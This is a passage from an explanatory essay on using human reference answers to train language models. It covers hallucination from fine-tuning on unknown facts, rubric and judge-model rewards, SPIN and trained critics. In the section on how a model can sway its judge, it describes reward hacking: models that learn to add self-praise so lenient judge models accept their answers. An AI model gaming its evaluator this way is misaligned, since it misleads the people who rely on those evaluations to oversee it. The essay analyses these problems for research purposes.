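| Maybe known only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Highly known only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The damage is clearest in the last row. After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. None of those questions had been in the training data, so the model hadn't memorized wrong answers to them. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that it had learned to give answers its own knowledge didn't support. The effect also extended to other kinds of questions. For instance, training on unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

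The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared only as it learned them. Gekhman and colleagues summarized this in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 *K* − 8.3 *U*,

where *K* is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has learned to answer correctly in training, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of it costs about 4.2 points. In the experiment with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Removing the unknown questions made almost no difference when training stopped early but prevented most of the damage when it continued.

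Training on questions the model sometimes answered correctly was also more useful than training only on those it always answered correctly, perhaps because it learned to recall facts it had stored less reliably. This is somewhat encouraging for human-written answers, which can help a model consistently recall facts that it otherwise gets right only some of the time.

These results come from one model and answers of a few words. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists other studies that support them. Kang et al. (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response imitates the training answers to other questions it couldn't answer. Sun et al. (2025) found that newly learned names become more likely to appear even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta made sure the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3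 matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Checking answers after they are written

A developer can test which answers the model can already produce without showing its outputs to writers. After a writer submits her answer, a program can sample many responses to the same question from the model and compare them with hers, so her answer stays independent of the outputs. At 170 responses per question, 10,000 questions require 1.7 million short outputs, which cost much less than paying experts to write. Longer answers are harder to compare, since a program would have to separate them into claims and judge which ones the model could already produce.

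A developer who removes every answer the model couldn't have given also removes every correction of a mistake the model makes every time. If the model always says that a drug is safe in pregnancy and a physician writes that it isn't, her answer counts as unknown to the model, and the filter removes it from the training data. The model's own outputs would then determine which corrections it is trained on, even though they never influenced what anyone wrote.

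Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the questions were unknown, the early-stopped model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, and left 41% unanswered. The model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Further training hardly changed the accuracy of the answers given by the model trained with "I don't know" answers. For medical questions, losing 7 points of correct answers to avoid 35 points of wrong ones is clearly worthwhile, but for a quiz it may not be. The physician's correction would still be missing from the model's answers, so the developer would need another way to supply it, such as letting the model look up a current source.

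### Human labels compared with the model's own

If fine-tuning works best on what a model already knows, its own labels might be better training material than people's. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared the two. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, so that the model can predict each label from all the others. It also applies simple rules of logic, such as that answer A can't be better than answer B if B is better than A. The score for a set of labels *D* is

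*U*(*D*) = α *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *P* measures how well the labels predict one another, *I* counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them.

Models were given pairs of answers from a dataset and had to choose the more helpful and harmless one in each pair. Models trained on human labels agreed with the majority of four annotators 65.5% of the time, while models trained on their own labels agreed 68.0% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a model trained on its own labels was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels.

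Accuracy alone doesn't explain why the model's labels worked so well, because models did worse with labels that were equally accurate but had random errors. The researchers suspect that a model's own labels are easier to learn from because they match how it already represents the task. This fits the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, although the experiment compared verdicts on existing answers, not answers that people and models had written. For written answers, Gekhman and colleagues cite Lin et al. (2024), who found that a model fine-tuned on text from a pretrained model stayed more factual than one fine-tuned on text from a version that could look things up, probably because the retrieved material contained facts that were new to the model. More accurate text can therefore make worse training data, and the same may well be true of an expert's answers.

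Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's regular human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model graded the answers, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have thought of them.

To show where the method fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. When asked only to pick the better poem, the model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem did not involve the sun. Human labels could have supplied that preference. A model may be equally unable to guess a hospital's policy on end-of-life care or a community's view of vaccines, and human-written answers to such questions are useful because they provide information the model lacks.

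*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found further weaknesses in methods that use no human labels or use them only for easy questions. The methods it tested could learn to track prominent features other than truth, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. Earlier tests may have missed these problems because their datasets were too clean. In real use, developers would have no correct labels to reveal such failures, so those who train without human labels still need some independent human answers for checking.

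## Reference answers as rewards: letting a machine make the comparison

Fine-tuning on a reference answer trains a model to reproduce a person's text, including its mistakes. Developers can instead let the model write its own answers and have a machine reward those that compare well with the reference. The model then trains on its current outputs, but no person has to read them. If the machine compares well, this would give developers the main benefit of having labelers compare outputs.

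The comparison is simplest when a question has one short answer. A program extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. This can still go wrong because, as Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier*, whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π depends on the question and the scoring criterion. Their system turns a checker's recurring errors into new rules, which it adopts only if a replay of earlier cases reveals no new mistakes. Developers can't rely on exact matches for a paragraph of advice, so they need another way to compare it with the reference.

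### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the reference

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reference can be used to reward the reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe a method called VeriFree that does this in three steps:

1. The model reads a question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*.
2. A program inserts the reference answer *y*\* where the model's own answer would go.
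3. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the reference at that point, *R* = π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*).

Suppose that after some reasoning, the model would write the reference in 30% of its attempts. An exact-match program would reward each attempt with 1 or 0, for an average of 0.3, whereas VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. If only one string of text is correct, the two rewards are the same on average, and VeriFree's is less noisy.

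Training then makes the better reasoning more likely. It also teaches the model to write the reference after that reasoning, but with a weight of *R* instead of the full weight used in ordinary fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues explain the weight with an example in which the reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" but the correct answer is 6. At full weight, the model would learn to write 6 after reasoning that concludes 7.

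The same weight also weakens the most needed corrections. If a model assigns a high probability to a drug being safe in pregnancy and only 2% to a physician's contrary answer, training pushes the model toward her answer with a fiftieth of the usual strength.

Longer references cause a different problem, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one unexpected synonym can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare the token probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, although only one token differs, and only slightly. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues therefore use the average, *r*, and subtract the average *r*′ that the model gives to the reference without any reasoning:

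reward = *r* − *r*′, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The subtraction removes the advantage of references that are easy to guess. Yu and colleagues also drop questions on which all the model's attempts earn similar rewards, since these are usually too easy or too hard. This filter may well remove questions whose reference contradicts an answer to which the model assigns high probability.

Both methods raised scores on questions with checkable answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.8% before training, 67.2% after VeriFree, and 65.9% after training in which a second model checked its answers against the references. Across seven tests with an older Qwen model, Yu and colleagues measured averages of 40.9 before training, 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree, 52.0 for a method with a checking model, and 53.6 for their method.

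Neither experiment tested answers that people had written without AI. Both used questions and answers from the WebInstruct dataset. Zhou and colleagues kept only references of fewer than seven tokens and had a language model remove low-quality examples, but neither step checks who wrote an answer. Results from such short references are also weak evidence of how the method would handle a page of medical advice.

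### Counting shared words

A cheaper approach is to count how many words the model's answer shares with the reference. This had failed for OpenAI's summaries, where the ROUGE score was no better than chance at ranking the improved model's work. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried again with newer models and BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

BLEU = *BP* · exp( Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ ).

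Here *p*ₙ is the share of the answer's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, for *n* from 1 to 4. The weights *w*ₙ set how much each length counts, and *BP* penalizes answers shorter than the reference.

Chang and colleagues first checked BLEU against users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references per question, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with about 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for picking the longer answer.

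They then used BLEU as a reward on 5,000 difficult prompts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four benchmarks before training, 40.0 after fine-tuning on the references, 44.6 after training with the BLEU reward and 45.9 after training with a reward model. For a Llama model, fine-tuning did slightly better than either reward. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%.

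People had written 45.2% of the references in the pool from which Chang and colleagues chose their prompts. Models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest, as well as all the references in the test against users' choices. The results of that test are still a reason for caution about human references. Agreement with users' choices was usually above 72% with a single reference by a strong model, but it fell to 60.9% with one by a very small model, which was worse than choosing by length. Agreement also fell sharply as the reference and the answers differed more in length. A three-sentence reference from a busy expert may therefore be correct but still a poor standard for judging a model's three-hundred-word answer.

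### Judge models and rubrics

A judge model is a language model that reads an answer and grades it. It can recognize the same advice in different words, which BLEU can't. The developer can show it the reference and ask for a mark from 1 to 10, or first turn the reference into a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, compared these options. The basic rubric reward is

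*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if answer *y* meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. In the version that did best overall, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The table gives the overall HealthBench score for each kind of training.

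| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on reference | 35.9% |

The references were much more useful as a basis for rubrics than as text to imitate. When a model used them to write rubrics, the results were nearly 4 points higher than when it wrote rubrics without them, and about as good as with the physicians' rubrics. If this holds more widely, an expert could write an answer without seeing any model output and have a model turn it into a rubric.

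But Gunjal and colleagues say experts or stronger language models wrote their reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well answers written without AI would work. The test also favors rubrics, because HealthBench grades by rubric and the same model served as judge in training and evaluation. It is somewhat reassuring that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rubric training beat training on a judge's unaided marks by up to 7% in relative terms.

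A rubric drawn from a reference can also contain far more than the reference. In one published example, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric gives points for this and for explaining polarity, the role of solubility constants, the effect of emulsifiers and more. The reference would earn 5 of the 24 points for positive criteria. A language model chose the criteria for the other 19 points, so even if a chemist had written that sentence without AI, most of the training signal would still have come from a model.

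Rubrics can also supplement references on questions with a definite answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, notes that checking the final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it, and describes rubrics that penalize faulty mathematical steps even when the result is right.

### How a model can sway its judge

When a machine makes the comparison, the model can learn to persuade the machine instead of a labeler. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) describes how other researchers found that models trained with rubrics began to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". Judge models often accepted these claims.

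Judge models also tend to approve too much. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs, then had each model check all of the feedback. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. If a model writes 16 answers to a question and 4 are right, the judge will accept about 13 on average, and 9 of those will be wrong.

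A reference or a rubric gives the judge a firmer basis for its decision. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size agree more often with human preferences, and helped small judges the most. But a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a language model and synthetic answers to compare rubrics. It warns that such a model may misjudge what it can't verify, such as complex code, and suggests running the code.

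It's unclear whether a judge model is easier to mislead than a person. A judge model doesn't get tired, and a developer can easily test it by adding a line of self-praise to thousands of wrong answers and measuring how many more it accepts. But the model in training gets far more chances to mislead a judge model than a person. With 20,000 questions and 16 answers to each, it gets 320,000 chances in a single pass through the data, and a trick that works on a fixed judge keeps working. A judge trained on human comparisons may also have learned those labelers' weaknesses, as a reward model does.

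### Always preferring the reference

A developer can do without a judge by assuming that the reference is always better. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a method on this assumption, called SPIN. In each round, the current model answers every question in a set of reference answers. The next version then trains to prefer the reference *y* to the model's answer *y*′. The loss for each pair is

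−log σ( λ log[ *p*_new(*y* | *x*) / *p*_old(*y* | *x*) ] − λ log[ *p*_new(*y*′ | *x*) / *p*_old(*y*′ | *x*) ] ).

This is the ranking loss used for reward models, except that an answer's score is how much more probable it has become since the last round, multiplied by a constant λ. The loss falls when the reference becomes more probable and the model's own answer becomes less probable.

Chen and colleagues prove that this training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the references. At the start of a round, the new and old versions are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model already answers exactly as people do, then in any pair of answers, either one is equally likely to be the reference. A change that puts one answer 1 point ahead lowers the loss to 0.31 when that answer is the reference, but raises it to 1.31 when it is the model's. The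 average is 0.81, which is higher than 0.69. Any other change in the difference between the scores also raises the average loss, so training leaves the model as it is.

Under ideal conditions, each round changes the probability of an answer according to

*p*_new ∝ *p*_old · (*p*_human / *p*_old)^(1/λ).

If people answer a question correctly 80% of the time and λ is 2, a model that is right 60% of the time improves to 71%, 76% and 78% in three rounds. A model that starts at 90% falls to 86%, 83% and 82%. With more rounds, both converge to 80%, so the method has the same limit as the counterfactual oracle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers caps performance.

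In their experiment, a model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank toward zero, as the theory predicts. More fine-tuning on the same answers added less than 1 point. Although Chen and colleagues write of human responses throughout, their references came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so their model moved toward the distribution of another chatbot's responses.

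### A critic that keeps learning

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the fixed assumption with a critic that trains alongside the model. The critic receives an expert's reference answer and the model's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the reference, and the model gets 1 if the critic picks the model's answer instead. Both get part of the reward for a tie, which keeps training stable once the answers become hard to tell apart.

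Their experiments are especially useful because they compare several ways of using the same references. The three tasks were Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems; and poetry, for which GPT-5 compared the model's poem with the expert's. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks.

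| Training | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poetry, wins against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on references | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Always preferring the reference | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Probability of the reference | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| Trained critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

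The row for always preferring the reference comes from a method closely related to SPIN. On DeepMath, both this method and fine-tuning made the model worse. The trained critic did nearly as well as an answer-checking program on Countdown and much worse than one on DeepMath, but no such program exists for poetry.

Cai and colleagues call the poems expert human poems, so these are the references in the experiments most likely to be people's own work, but that description doesn't establish that the poets worked without AI. A language model, GPT-5, judged the results, so the 25% win rate reflects its preferences in poetry.

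This method rewards the model when its critic mistakes the model's answer for an expert's. The critic keeps training on the answers that fooled it, which makes this less worrying. It also trains on a store of past answers so that it doesn't forget how to spot old tricks. Without this store, a smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. But the critic is rewarded for picking out the expert's answer, not the better one. If the model began to write better answers than the experts, a good critic would learn to identify them by that difference, and the model would get no reward for them.

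### One question under each reward

Suppose a user says her houseplant's leaves are turning yellow and asks what to do. The reference answer is "Water it less often." The model answers, "Feel the soil first. If it is wet, water less often. If it is dry, water more." The model's answer is better because too much water and too little can both turn leaves yellow. The table compares its rewards with those for an answer that repeats the reference. I invented the probabilities and the judge's marks.

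| Reward | Model's better answer | Copy of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference (VeriFree) | 0.018 | 0.39 |
| Average probability, minus the average without reasoning | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shared words and word pairs | 0.12 | 1 |
| Judge's mark, with reference | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rubric based on the reference | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Self-play | rejected | no preference |

The methods in the first two rows reward reasoning according to how likely it makes the reference. After careful reasoning that considers both causes, the model gives the four words of the reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.75, with a product of 0.018 and an average of 0.46. After careless reasoning that blames too much water, it gives them 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, with a product of 0.39 and an average of 0.80. The average without any reasoning is 0.50, so the careful reasoning gets no reward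 and the careless reasoning gets 0.30.

The table measures shared words with a simplified BLEU that counts single words and adjacent pairs. In the better answer, 4 of 17 words and 1 of 16 pairs match the reference, so it scores √(4/17 × 1/16), or 0.12. The opposite advice, "Water it more often," would score 0.5.

The rubric has three criteria. Telling the user to water less is essential and has a weight of 1. Explaining that too much water turns leaves yellow has a weight of 0.7, and mentioning the soil has a weight of 0.3. A strict judge gives the better answer credit only for mentioning the soil, so it scores 0.3 out of 2. A more generous judge also accepts the answer's conditional advice to water less, which raises its score to 1.3 and puts it ahead of the copy.

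Only the rubric can rank the better answer above the reference, and it does so using information and judgment that machines supplied. The remark about soil wasn't in the reference, so the model that wrote the rubric must have added it, and the judge had to accept conditional advice as good enough. The other rewards stay closer to what the person wrote, so they can't score an improvement above it. A developer who wants the model being trained to surpass its references has to rely more on a judge that the model can sway.

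More references help somewhat. If a second person had answered, "Check the soil first," the better answer's shared-word score would rise from 0.12 to 0.28, still far below the score of 1 for copying either person's answer. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers in mathematics, which improved results slightly. But those answers were different ways of writing the same result, whereas two gardeners may disagree about the plant.

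### Criteria that nobody foresaw

Labelers who write references in advance can't respond to a fault that appears only during training. Models trained by Chang and colleagues began up to half of their answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The habit is harmless, but it shows that training can produce behavior that comparison with the references neither encourages nor penalizes enough to prevent.

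Gunjal and colleagues had tried to anticipate such problems by including pitfalls in their rubrics, but the score was 37.2% with or without them. They suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes another model will make, and that the task often needs human intuition and expertise.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a related difficulty that people have, called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. The researchers observed this when people used their tool EvalGen, which proposes automatic checks for a model's outputs, asks people to grade some of the outputs, and selects the checks that best match their grades. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

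Criteria drift is a serious objection to hiding model outputs from everyone. A physician who writes a rubric from the question alone might never think to forbid an invented clinic phone number, though she would object as soon as she saw one. Her new criterion would be sensible, but it would no longer be independent of the model. Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria drift raises serious questions about approaches that assume people can evaluate independently of the outputs they see.

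Rezaei and colleagues use OpenAI's o3-mini to add criteria to a human-written rubric during training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model being trained and one from an earlier version of it. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new weighted criteria. In their example, a rubric awards 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two can reveal that the rubric neither penalizes the irrelevant fact nor rewards the useful remark.

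Across several tests, this improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct. If o3-mini adds a criterion that rewards a confident tone, the rubric gets worse even though it has more criteria.

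That risk is built into the design, because the instructions require o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two answers rather than on its own knowledge. The original rubrics may not be fully independent either. People wrote them, but each expert task also includes sample model responses and ratings.

### A separate team to inspect outputs

Developers could divide the work between two groups. One group writes reference answers and never sees the model's outputs. The other reads a sample of outputs from each version of the model, looks for faults and proposes new criteria. This second group's opinions of individual outputs don't enter the training data, so the model isn't directly rewarded for pleasing them.

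Model outputs can still influence the reward through the criteria that inspectors add. If inspectors admire the model's long lists of warnings and add a criterion for them, worth 2 of 20 points, to 10,000 rubrics, a tenth of the possible reward on those questions depends on what one version of the model happened to write. The next version will write more warnings, and the inspectors may come to see them as normal.

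One precaution is to let inspectors add penalties but not rewards. The model then can't earn extra points by impressing them, and the invented phone number would still lead to a new rule. But useful surprises, such as the remark about carbon dioxide, go unrewarded unless someone in the first group thinks of them independently.

The answer writers can also vet each proposed rule. An inspector would describe the fault in general terms, such as "gives contact details that the user can't verify", without quoting the output. Several writers would then decide, from the question and the description alone, whether the fault matters and how much weight to give it. If nine out of ten physicians' existing reference answers would also break the rule, it probably reflects something the inspectors have grown used to in the model's answers, and the physicians should at least discuss it before it enters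 a rubric.

Under this arrangement, the model's outputs still determine which subjects are discussed. It also can't catch faults that the inspectors overlook, as hurried evaluators often did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Inspectors therefore need more time than ordinary labelers, and they need the independent references so they can look first at the questions where the model and the experts disagree.
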